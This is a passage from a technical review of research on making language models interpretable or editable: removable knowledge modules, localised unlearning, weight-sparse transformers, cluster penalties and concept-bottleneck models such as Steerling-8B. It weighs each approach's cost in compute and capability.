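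Deleting an article permanently would do more damage than switching it off. An operator could set the article's 100 sinks to zero for good, but other articles share those sinks. Each deletion removes 1.25% of the pool, so about 55 unrelated deletions would remove half of it. The experiments tested only switching, which leaves the article's knowledge in the stored weights. Switching may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but not for one that publishes the weights.

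### Letting removable text train the shared neurons

Roland and colleagues point out that GRAM's auxiliary spread limits how often removable text updates the shared parameters, whereas in NULLs this text always updates them. NULLs should therefore harm the fit to data less, because the shared neurons miss no training, but they should also isolate the removable text less well. Raising the spread in GRAM improved the fit and weakened isolation.

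NULLs can isolate a fact that appears in only one article without this restriction, because training on millions of other articles counteracts that fact in the shared neurons. Dangerous knowledge is rarely confined to one document. Thousands of virology papers repeat the same basic facts, so if each paper were its own source, the shared neurons would learn those facts, and switching off a single paper would do little to remove them. A developer could label all virology as one source, but every virology paper would still train the shared neurons.

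The best evidence on larger sources is a test with the Harry Potter books. Ghosal and colleagues trained another 1-billion-parameter model on 3.8 billion tokens, made up of the seven books, treated as one source, and web text divided into 5,000 clusters by subject. With the books' sinks off, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model trained without them. Making it reproduce passages with adversarial prompts, or teaching it the books again by fine-tuning, was also about as hard as with that model. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed an ordinary unlearning method within ten steps. This is strong evidence of removal, but a series of novels has many names and events of its own, so it is probably easier to separate than cybersecurity, which shares much of its content with ordinary programming.

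Adding modules to GRAM hardly changed its alignment tax on general stories when the total fraction of removable data stayed the same, so the number of units may matter less than how much they share.

### Writing facts into a finished model

A developer who already has a trained model might prefer to add new information in a known place. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) did this with invented personal data to check whether unlearning methods change the right weights.

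They started with OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters and divided 1,200 invented people into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, which excluded the embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer blocks. They then continued training on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text and 3.4 billion tokens about the invented people. Text about a person updated only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text updated the whole network.

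General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, HellaSwag (a test of choosing plausible continuations) and the two ARC science tests, masked and unmasked training both gave scores slightly above or below the original model's. The largest exception was a 4% difference on ARC-Easy for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the trend was reversed on the harder ARC test. This experiment is a less demanding test of masking than pretraining with masks, because the models already had their general abilities and continued to use them in training on ordinary text.

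The restriction made the models worse at memorising, so they could answer questions about fewer of the invented people than models trained without masks. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorised enough to be useful. Lack of storage space alone can't explain this, because 5% of the smaller model's weights was enough, and 2% of the larger model's is more than twice as many weights. Perhaps a small fraction of the weights cannot change a layer's output enough when the rest stay fixed. In early tests, whole neurons and attention heads worked about as well as scattered weights, so the choice of weights seemed to matter little.

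Boglioni and colleagues compared existing unlearning methods with one that could change only the weights assigned to the groups it had to forget. Knowing where the facts were stored made them much easier to remove.

| Method | Change in MMLU, 1 billion parameters | Change in MMLU, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Known location | −1.2 to −0.4 points | −1.5 to +0.7 points |
| SimNPO, location unknown | −2.9 to −0.7 points | −30.8 to −25.1 points |

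The ranges cover four kinds of personal data. SimNPO, which trains a model to give the unwanted answers a low probability, was the strongest existing method at forgetting email addresses in the smaller model. MemFlex lowered the larger model's MMLU scores only slightly, but further training brought back many of the email addresses it had supposedly removed. The method that stores the data in a known location leaked the fewest addresses.

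Even so, the chosen weights are not a removable module. They make up 15% of the eligible weights for the three groups to be forgotten, and they were already part of a working network before it was trained on the personal data. Boglioni and colleagues therefore made the network forget the data by retraining those weights rather than setting them to zero.

### Whether a fact has one place

All these methods assume that a developer can confine a fact to a known set of parameters, but ordinary training may store it in several sets. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* tracks 230 facts through the training of two OLMo models, using six question formats. If a fact were stored in one place, a model that could retrieve it in one format should soon be able to retrieve it in any other format it had mastered. The 7-billion-parameter model failed to do this by the expected point in 47.9% of cases,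 and the 32-billion-parameter model failed in 50.3%.

The small sets of neurons and attention heads that the paper identifies are also specific to one format. In a test on countries' official languages, deleting the set for one fact in one format lowered accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. The search is designed to favour sets that are selective in this way, so the result shows that separate sets exist but does not rule out a store that the formats also share.

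*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) provides evidence for a more centralised mechanism. For many entities, including people and places, activating a single neuron was enough to restore a model's access to facts about that entity. The two findings are compatible if one neuron identifies the entity and different later components extract the answer for each format, though neither paper establishes this.

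Deleting the set for one format is also less effective when the model reasons in writing before it answers. In one test on landmarks, the deletion lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first.

Isolation during training avoids part of the problem of separate encodings, because isolation depends on which document the model is reading, not on how someone later asks about it. But the article-level test of NULLs used only fill-in-the-blank questions, so it could have missed knowledge that other formats or written reasoning would reveal. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* suggests that duplicate encodings may also waste capacity. If so, a method that made a network store each fact once could in principle lower its loss. Sinks don't do this, because they control which neurons a document uses, not how many times those neurons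 encode a fact.

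## Sparse and clustered connections

All the methods so far use some information about each text, such as its subject, its source or at least where the document ends. Restricting the connections inside a network requires no such information. The aim is to let a person follow how the network reaches a prediction. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. The parts responsible for simple tasks became much smaller, but the networks needed at least 100 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability.

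### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training update, they kept the same fraction of weights in every matrix, choosing those largest in absolute value, and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

Training starts with every weight available, and the fraction allowed to be nonzero falls steadily over the first half of the run. The program still computes gradients for the weights at zero, so a weight can return if an update makes it large enough to displace another. Unlike a mask on updates, this constraint removes connections, which restricts what the network can compute.

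Gao and colleagues also limited activations, keeping about a quarter of them nonzero at each point in the network. They left one component dense, a table that adjusts each prediction based on the token just before it. The table is easy to understand, and with it the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens tend to follow which.

Sparse weights should make a network easier to interpret because each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels (single entries in the vector passed between layers). This makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many channels.

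### Smaller circuits at equal loss

A *circuit* is a small part of a network that can perform a task when the rest is disabled. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find a circuit, they gave every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes a channel) an on/off switch. A switched-off node always outputs its average value over the training data. They then trained only the switches, to lower both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

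They then compared a sparse and a dense network with the same pretraining loss. At any given task loss, the sparse network's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Because this comparison holds general ability equal, the alignment tax is the extra compute the sparse network needs to reach that ability.

Their main measure of size is the number of *edges*, the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes. This measure inherently favours sparse networks. If a circuit keeps ten inputs and ten neurons, a dense network has 100 edges between them, while a sparse one might have a dozen. The number of edges is still a reasonable measure of the work of reading a circuit, since a person would have to account for every edge.

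The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron activates on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so a reader who started from those components without knowing the task would need to rule out only 32 irrelevant edges.

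Harder tasks produced less tidy circuits. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the network averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The six channels involved have 283 edges, and components left out of this simplified description add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be hard to trace without data from the task. But the description let them predict that the network would make mistakes on very long lists, where the average becomes too diluted to show the nesting. The full network did make this mistake, as did dense networks of similar ability.

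### Three ways to count the cost

Gao and colleagues varied the number of nonzero weights and the width of the network separately. They also tried longer training.

| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same width | Worse | Smaller |
| Greater width, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training tokens | Better | Generally larger |

At a fixed width, a developer has to trade ability for legibility. Widening the network allows both to improve at once. Training for longer recovers ability but makes the network less legible, so it can't substitute for widening.

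Widening a network helps even when the number of nonzero weights is fixed, because there are more places to put them. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the choice of positions carries about 11 bits of information per nonzero weight, in addition to the weight's value. If the trend in the table's second row extends back to a fully dense network, a sparse network fits the data better than a dense one with the same number of nonzero weights, so the tax is negative by that measure.

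It is very large when measured in compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, for both training and use, as dense ones of comparable ability. Suppose a sparse network has $N$ weights, $n$ of them nonzero, and matches a dense network with $M$ weights trained on the same number of tokens. If the hardware processes zeros like any other number, then

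$$\text{compute ratio} \approx \frac{M}{N} = \frac{M}{n} \times \frac{n}{N}.$$

The first factor is the number of ordinary weights that each nonzero weight is worth, and the second is the fraction of weights that are nonzero. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the estimate by Gao and colleagues is consistent with each nonzero weight being worth one to ten ordinary weights. The sparse network uses its nonzero weights efficiently, but nearly all of its multiplications are by zero.

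A compute ratio between 0.001 and 0.01 is far lower than the 0.90 to 0.96 that Roland and colleagues found for removable modules on general text. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, as in the earlier illustrations, a sparse network would have a loss 26% to 41% higher than a dense one trained with the same compute.

#### Why the hardware can't skip the zeros

Modern AI chips do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply large rectangular blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the chip's other units. The nonzero weights in a sparse network are scattered irregularly, so almost every block contains some of them and the chip can't skip it. The other units can pick out individual weights, but Gao and colleagues found that using them saved time only when less than about 1% of the weights were nonzero.

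Another obstacle is that sparsity can speed up only part of training. Each layer requires three large matrix multiplications per update: one for the prediction, one to pass the gradient back to the previous layer, and one for the gradient of the layer's own weights. The first two use the sparse weights, so a program could skip the zeros. The third does not, and the method needs its full result to decide which weights to keep. If all three take equal time, eliminating the first two would speed up training by at most a factor of three. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight, including those at zero.

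Some of this waste looks avoidable. Gao and colleagues put off several optimisations that would have slowed their research, and they mention many inactive neurons as another source of inefficiency. But they think part of the gap is permanent, because a chip that could send any weight to any arithmetic unit would need space for the wiring. Even hardware designed for sparse networks therefore couldn't match the density of arithmetic on an ordinary chip. They are more hopeful about combining sparse weights with mixture-of-experts layers, which let the computer skip whole experts.

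The same problem limits how large these networks can be. Gao and colleagues have not scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a network with 50 million nonzero weights has 50 billion in total, and the computer has to process all of them. A developer could use a narrower network and keep a larger fraction of its weights, but would lose the interpretability that the constraint was meant to provide.

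In the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this "a terrible cost" and says the need to pretrain a special network is a downside the team accepts in exchange for clean circuits.

### Bridges to an ordinary network

One way to avoid the penalty of sparsity is to keep the deployed network dense and train a sparse one to explain it. Gao and colleagues connected the two with *bridges*, one before each attention or MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense network's activations into the sparse network's, and a decoder that converts them back.

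Training pushes the two sets of activations to match after conversion. It also runs hybrid networks, which start in one network, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and penalises them when their predictions differ from the dense network's. Sparse and dense blocks can be combined in $2^L$ ways in a network with $L$ blocks, so the researchers trained only on hybrids with a single crossing.

They tested the bridges on two tasks in a four-layer dense network. In the first, they found a channel in the sparse network that recorded the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and sent the change across a bridge. The dense network became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second, they altered a channel associated with lines that end in a colon, such as those beginning with "while". The dense network's prediction again changed in the expected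 direction, but less sharply.

The dense network's weights don't change, so it stays as capable and costs no more to run. The developer still has to pay for training the sparse network. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing this expense by training it only on a narrow set of texts that matter for safety, such as those involving deception or refusals. They call the bridge results preliminary, and two hand-picked channels can't show that the networks compute most things in the same way. The same tokens are hard for both kinds of network to predict, about as consistently as for two dense networks trained from different random seeds. This is weaker evidence of similar computation than the bracket mistake they share, because different mechanisms can fail on the same difficult tokens.

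A bridge also doesn't localise anything in the dense network. A developer could use the bridge to find or adjust a concept, but deleting part of the sparse network doesn't change the dense one.

Other researchers are looking for sparse structure in ordinary networks, which would avoid the special training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that ordinary MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on interpretability, describes the hope of identifying *interference weights*, connections between concepts that arise only because many concepts share a small space and that are useless or harmful to the model. Removing them accurately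 might recover a sparse network from a finished dense one.

### Whether the small circuits are faithful

A circuit can perform a task without being the part of the network that normally performs it. Gao and colleagues checked for this by deleting the circuit and leaving everything else on, which severely damaged performance on the task. They acknowledge that their circuits don't pass a stricter test, in which irrelevant nodes take values drawn at random from ordinary text instead of staying fixed at their averages.

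Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer networks trained on children's stories and mostly reproduced the main result. On two of three tasks, the sparse networks had smaller circuits than a dense one, even though Drori measured size by counting nodes rather than edges, which would have favoured the sparse networks automatically. On the third task, recognising questions, only two of the three sparse networks had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

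Drori also found a reason to doubt the circuits that pruning produces. In a made-up, meaningless task, the network had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The network had no reason to learn the meaningless rule, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that served other purposes.

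Some nodes also played different roles in a circuit than in the full network. In one circuit, a node responded to female names, but in the full network it responded to male ones. In another, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, but in the full network it focused on the name.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right continuation is "him" because it refers to Leo. In the sentences used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second's. The full network was right 89% of the time on these sentences and 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits almost always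 failed on same-gender sentences, which means they used the opposite of the second name's gender instead.

Drori's circuits may be less faithful than the originals. Drori set disabled nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might have been more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. The network's normalisation step, which rescales activations to a standard size, may also contribute to the problem. When pruning removes most of the signal, this step amplifies what remains, so a few nodes can have a much larger effect than before. Keeping the original scale made the circuits much larger, but improved their behaviour on same-gender sentences in only one of the two networks tested.

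Drori attributes these failures to the pruning method and doesn't take them as evidence against sparse training. But they make the benefit of sparse training harder to judge, because the sixteenfold figure comes from the same kind of pruning. Drori proposes repeating the comparison with a method that finds faithful circuits. A commenter on the post suggested one such method, in which an adversary chooses which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to disable, so that a circuit can't rely on a convenient combination of deletions.

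### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights without pruning the rest of the network. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions to describe when the weight matters. One function returned true only at the keywords "import" and "from".

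To test a function $f$, they restored the weight only where $f$ was true. If $L_0$ is the network's normal loss, $L_{\varnothing}$ its loss with the weight at zero everywhere and $L_f$ its loss with the weight restored where $f$ is true, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}.$$

A weight counted as interpretable if restoring it where $f$ was true recovered at least 75% of its effect and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The function also had to be false for at least half of all tokens. The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed on text not used to write the functions. The last column uses a stricter test, which required the average score over ten samples to pass reliably.

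| Network | One sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories (from Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories (from Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense networks is large, and Drori's criticism of pruned circuits does not apply to it, so sparse training does seem to change the network itself. The gap also held for all four language models used to write the functions, although the choice of model changed the percentages by up to about 30 points.

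Even so, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best network failed the stricter test. Some may have roles that the functions couldn't express, since most functions referred to a single token or its neighbours. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that a function that predicts when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight computes. A reader who understood every weight separately would still have to work out how thousands of them combine.

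### Penalties that favour clusters

A milder way to restrict connections is to divide the neurons into groups and discourage connections between groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) did this for small networks and reported little loss of accuracy. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to language models and tested whether the clusters were easier to understand.

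They divide the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix $W$ into $k$ clusters and measure *clusterability*, the share of the total squared weight that lies within clusters:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}, \qquad L = L_{\text{CE}} - \lambda\, C$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $C = 1$, no connection links different clusters. Because the weights are squared, one large connection between clusters is penalized more than several small ones with the same total magnitude.

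Ordinary training doesn't produce such clusters. When Golechha and colleagues searched an image classifier for the best division into two clusters, $C$ was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. With the penalty, two passes of fine-tuning raised $C$ from 0.24 to 0.97 in Pythia-70m with four clusters. The researchers cut each layer into equal consecutive blocks, since a more careful initial grouping gave no lasting benefit. This agrees with the earlier argument that reordering neurons doesn't change what a network computes.

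#### What the clusters cost

Golechha and colleagues conclude that overall performance did not fall, and their simplest tests support this. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (finding the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by a fixed number) perfectly while its components separated completely. A clustered image classifier was over 95% accurate on each of ten kinds of object. But by their count, the connections that the penalty discouraged made up only 0.4% of the classifier's parameters, so nearly all of the network was unconstrained.

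The results for language models are more informative. For GPT-2, the researchers increased clusterability in each layer until it stopped rising or performance began to fall, and reported the highest value they reached. The tax is zero by design here, so the measure shows how much clustering is possible without hurting performance, but not how much performance would fall with more. When they fine-tuned Gemma, a model with about a billion parameters, on chemistry questions, the clustered version performed worse than the unclustered one. This contradicts their general conclusion and suggests that the tax is not always negligible.

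Their theoretical analysis gives a reason to expect a tax in networks that pack many concepts into a layer. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for roughly $e^{\varepsilon^2 n/8}$ nearly perpendicular directions, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated overlap. If every concept has to stay within one of $k$ equal clusters, the number falls to about $k\,e^{\varepsilon^2 n/(8k)}$. With 4,096 neurons, four clusters and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it drops from about 780 million to about 670. These bounds are rough, but they show how separation could harm language modelling even if it doesn't harm the recognition of ten kinds of object.

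#### Clusters without subjects

The clustered image classifier had smaller circuits. On average, an unclustered network used 61% more parameters to recognise a given kind of object. The connections between clusters were too few to explain this directly, so Golechha and colleagues infer that the penalty had reorganised the rest of the network. The reduction is small compared with the sixteenfold difference from sparse weights, although the two studies measure circuits differently.

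The penalty did not make the clusters more specialised. Golechha and colleagues switched off one cluster at a time to see which tasks needed it, then left only one on at a time to see which tasks it could perform alone. In the penalised image classifier, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in the unpenalised network specialised in the same way. In Gemma, no cluster specialised in a branch of chemistry, with or without the penalty.

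Golechha and colleagues suggest that their penalty may operate at the wrong level of detail. They applied it to separate weight matrices, so information from different clusters could mix again in the layers between them. Clusters that continued through several layers might work better, but the penalty would still not depend on which subjects each cluster stored. If each cluster held half of a network's virology knowledge and half of its cooking knowledge, with no connections between clusters, $C$ would be 1, the same as if each subject had its own cluster. Training would favor giving each subject its own cluster only if doing so also lowered the prediction loss.

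Imposing structure can therefore worsen a network's performance without producing meaningful modules. In the Gemma experiment, the network got worse at chemistry, and its clusters corresponded to no part of the subject. Restricting connections can still help when something else identifies the subject. In the digit-compression experiment by Cloud and colleagues, labels separated the two groups of digits only after the researchers added penalties on the encoding. Training a virology module requires labels or a substitute, such as the document boundaries that EMO uses, to determine which texts belong together.

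## A concept layer built into the model

Labels can shape a network more directly if the network has to make its predictions from them. In a *concept bottleneck model*, one part of the network, $g$, converts an input $x$ into scores for a list of concepts that people have named, and another, $f$, computes the prediction $f(g(x))$ from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) gives the example of knee X-rays, where the concepts include bone spurs and the prediction is the severity of arthritis. A doctor who disagrees with the score for bone spurs can correct it and get a new prediction. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) traces the approach to older image classifiers that needed concept labels for every training example, a requirement that models trained on both images and text have since removed.

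On the tasks that Koh and colleagues chose, the bottleneck models made about as many errors as ordinary networks. An ordinary network that learned to predict the concepts as a side task, without having to use them, did better than either, but its answers couldn't be changed by correcting a concept. This suggests that learning the concepts helped the network, and that forcing every prediction through them lost some of that benefit.

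The tax depends on how complete the list of concepts is. If two X-rays have the same concept scores but come from patients with different degrees of arthritis, $f$ has to give both the same answer. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) warned that a narrow bottleneck may lose information the experts' concepts don't cover. It also found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images, so a score labelled "bone spurs" might depend on something else.

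An incomplete list of concepts is a much bigger problem for language. The label "Mediterranean cuisine" isn't enough to predict whether the next word in a passage is "the" or "a". The usual remedy is to add an unlabeled channel that learns whatever the named concepts miss, but this channel could end up accounting for nearly all of the model's predictions. Madsen and colleagues, whose scaling study came up earlier, call this failure *residual domination* and describe the resulting explanation as "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

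### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which develops interpretable models. Their largest model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens within a block of 64 instead of always predicting the next one. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), an outside paper that diagrams its architecture, calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

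An ordinary transformer ends with a list of numbers $h$ for each position, which the output layer converts into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B has a concept module between the two that splits $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{named concepts}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unnamed concepts}} + \;\varepsilon$$

Each activation $k_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly named concept $i$ is present, and $K_i$ is the direction that represents it. For unnamed concepts, the activations are $u_j$ and the directions are $U_j$. There are 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones, but in the finished model at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each position. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is the part of $h$ that the concepts don't account for.

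Because the output layer is linear, the score for a token $y$ splits the same way. If $W_y$ is that token's list of output weights, named concept $i$ contributes exactly $k_i K_i \cdot W_y$. A user can see, for instance, how much a concept for epidemiology added to the score for the word "virus".

#### Labels for a trillion tokens

No suitable list of concepts existed, so Madsen and colleagues built one. They divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each passage. They then grouped roughly 500 million tags into the final list and trained a smaller model to label the full training corpus. Labelling the corpus took about 2% of Steerling-8B's training compute, assuming the 0.6-billion-parameter labelling model used two operations per parameter per token. The scaling study's budgets exclude this compute, although a developer could reuse the labels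 for later models.

The labels apply to whole passages, so training has to work out which tokens express a concept. If $k_{c,t}$ is the activation of concept $c$ at token $t$, the predicted probability that the concept occurs somewhere in the passage is

$$k_c^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}).$$

With two tokens at 0.5 each, this gives 0.75. The *concept loss* penalises the difference between this probability and the label. A *reconstruction loss* trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones leave out, and an *independence loss* discourages them from duplicating the named ones. The last two losses update only the part of the module that predicts the unnamed concepts, so they don't directly train the transformer.

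Training also randomly drops the remainder at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, to discourage the model from relying on it. Pretraining often uses the labelled concepts in place of the predicted ones, because early predictions are poor. The final stage of training phases out this substitution.

### The remainder removes the bottleneck

Since $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever the concepts miss, the three parts always add up to $h$. Outside the special steps in training, the output layer therefore receives exactly what it would receive in an ordinary transformer. Each score would split exactly even if the concept activations were random, because the remainder would make up the difference, so an exact split is not evidence that the concepts carry useful information.

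It also means the module does not limit which functions the finished network can compute. Any tax has to come from the extra losses, the random dropping and substitution during training, and the computation the module uses.

Madsen and colleagues tested a true bottleneck by training a model without the remainder. Its backbone (the transformer without the concept module) had 1.5 billion parameters. Validation loss was higher throughout training than for the same design with the remainder. Accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the remainder. Guessing would score 25%, so removing the remainder lost nearly half of the improvement over chance. They kept the remainder because they could not be sure how the gap in performance would grow with scale.

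That result seems to conflict with an earlier one from the same company. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described a design without a remainder and reported that models with and without the concept module had almost overlapping accuracy curves. They called interpretability a "fixed tax", based on three model sizes for each kind of backbone. A later memory-saving change may explain the difference. It restricts the unnamed concepts to combinations of 256 directions, while $h$ has 2,304 dimensions in the model that did badly. Without a remainder, much of what the transformer had computed would then not reach the output layer.

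Removing the remainder from a model that trained with it seems to do less harm. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing it had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Training had prepared the model for this by randomly dropping the remainder. But the unnamed concepts stayed in place, so the test doesn't show how well the model would work with named concepts alone.

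### The scaling study

To measure the tax, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of backbone, each with and without the concept module. One was autoregressive, predicting one token after another, and the other was the diffusion design used in Steerling-8B. They fitted a power law, $\ell = aC^{-b}$, to the best losses at four budgets from the fixed-compute sweeps described earlier. The table gives the fitted exponents and a separate estimate of the floor, with 90% intervals in brackets.

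| Network | Loss exponent $b$ | Exponent for ideal size | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.060 (0.058–0.062) | 0.528 | 1.86 (1.52–1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 0.070 (0.067–0.072) | 0.621 | 1.19 (0.49–1.59) |
| Diffusion | 0.053 (0.049–0.057) | 0.632 | 2.66 (1.95–2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.072 (0.069–0.075) | 0.686 | 1.94 (0.14–2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module shifts the exponents by "a small, fixed per-backbone offset". Because this offset changes the exponent $b$, the tax varies with scale. The offset is fixed only in the sense that each fitted line has a single slope.

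Madsen and colleagues go further in their web summary, writing that the models with concepts have the "same slope" as the others, with a small constant gap. The table contradicts this, since the intervals for the loss exponent with and without concepts don't overlap for either backbone.

#### What the exponents imply at larger budgets

Loss falls faster with compute when the model has the module. The paper does not include the coefficients $a$, so we can't calculate the size of the tax at a particular compute budget from the exponents alone, but they show how the tax would change as compute increases. By the earlier formula, the compute ratio grows in proportion to $C^{\,b_1/b_0 - 1}$, where $b_1$ is the exponent with the module and $b_0$ the exponent without it.

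| Backbone | Ratio after 10 times the compute | Ratio after 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 1.5 times as high | 3.2 times as high |
| Diffusion | 2.3 times as high | 12 times as high |

Suppose an autoregressive model with concepts starts with a compute ratio of 0.5. If the fits held, its ratio would reach 1 with 64 times the compute, and the tax would disappear. With 1,000 times the compute, the ratio would be about 1.6, and the model's advantage would keep growing as compute increased.

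That is hard to believe, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim it. They think the slopes with concepts are too steep because, as described earlier, a concept layer of fixed size hurts the smallest models most. The estimated floors are lower with concepts for both backbones, but they are no more reliable than the slopes because their intervals are wide and overlap.

The module's own computation accounts for part of the steepening. The module uses about 24% of the compute with a backbone of 200 million parameters, 13% with 800 million and 3% in Steerling-8B, according to the paper's formula for operations per token. If the best model at each budget trains on about 20 tokens per parameter, this share falls from roughly 20% to 9% over the range of budgets, which would raise the compute ratio by a factor of about 1.1. The autoregressive exponents imply a factor of 1.8 over the same range, so something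 else must contribute. The concept loss may interfere more with small models, or the fits may be inaccurate because each uses only four points.

For the diffusion models, the exponent also depends on how researchers measure the loss. Diffusion models have no exact equivalent of next-token loss, so Madsen and colleagues compared four ways to estimate it. For models without concepts, $b$ ranged from 0.039 to 0.071 depending on the method, a difference larger than the shift they attribute to the module. They used the same method for both models in each pair, so the comparison is fair, but another method could give a shift of a different size.

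#### The range that the fits cover

The fits cover a 17-fold range of compute for ordinary models, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations, and a 31-fold range for models with concepts, from $10^{19}$ to about $3 \times 10^{20}$. Both ranges are much narrower than the three orders of magnitude that Madsen and colleagues say the study spans. Only three of the four budgets roughly match between the two kinds of model.

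Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets. By the plain power law, a model should have reached the same loss with about a fourteenth of the compute Steerling-8B used, so the steep improvement did not continue. The model's training also had problems unrelated to concepts, which may have raised its loss. Madsen and colleagues did not train an ordinary model of the same size on the same data, so nobody has measured the tax at 8 billion parameters. If the module's only effect were to use up its share of the compute, the tax would be about 3%.

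The study is fairly good evidence against a tax that grows steeply at small scale, since both pairs of fits point the other way. It doesn't show that the tax is small or constant.

### Benchmarks against other models

Comparing Steerling-8B with models from other developers gives weaker evidence. Madsen and colleagues report that it scores within about 10% of those models' average on seven benchmarks, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The last column leaves out the two mathematics tests.

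| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven tests | Average of the five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek overall only because of its mathematics scores. On the five other tests, it scores below every other model in the table. Its mathematics scores come largely from a second stage of training on 150 billion tokens with much more mathematics and code, which raised its GSM8K score from 14.0% to 44.4%. LLaDA is the most natural comparison because it is also a diffusion model. It scores about 10 points higher on average, with twice the compute.

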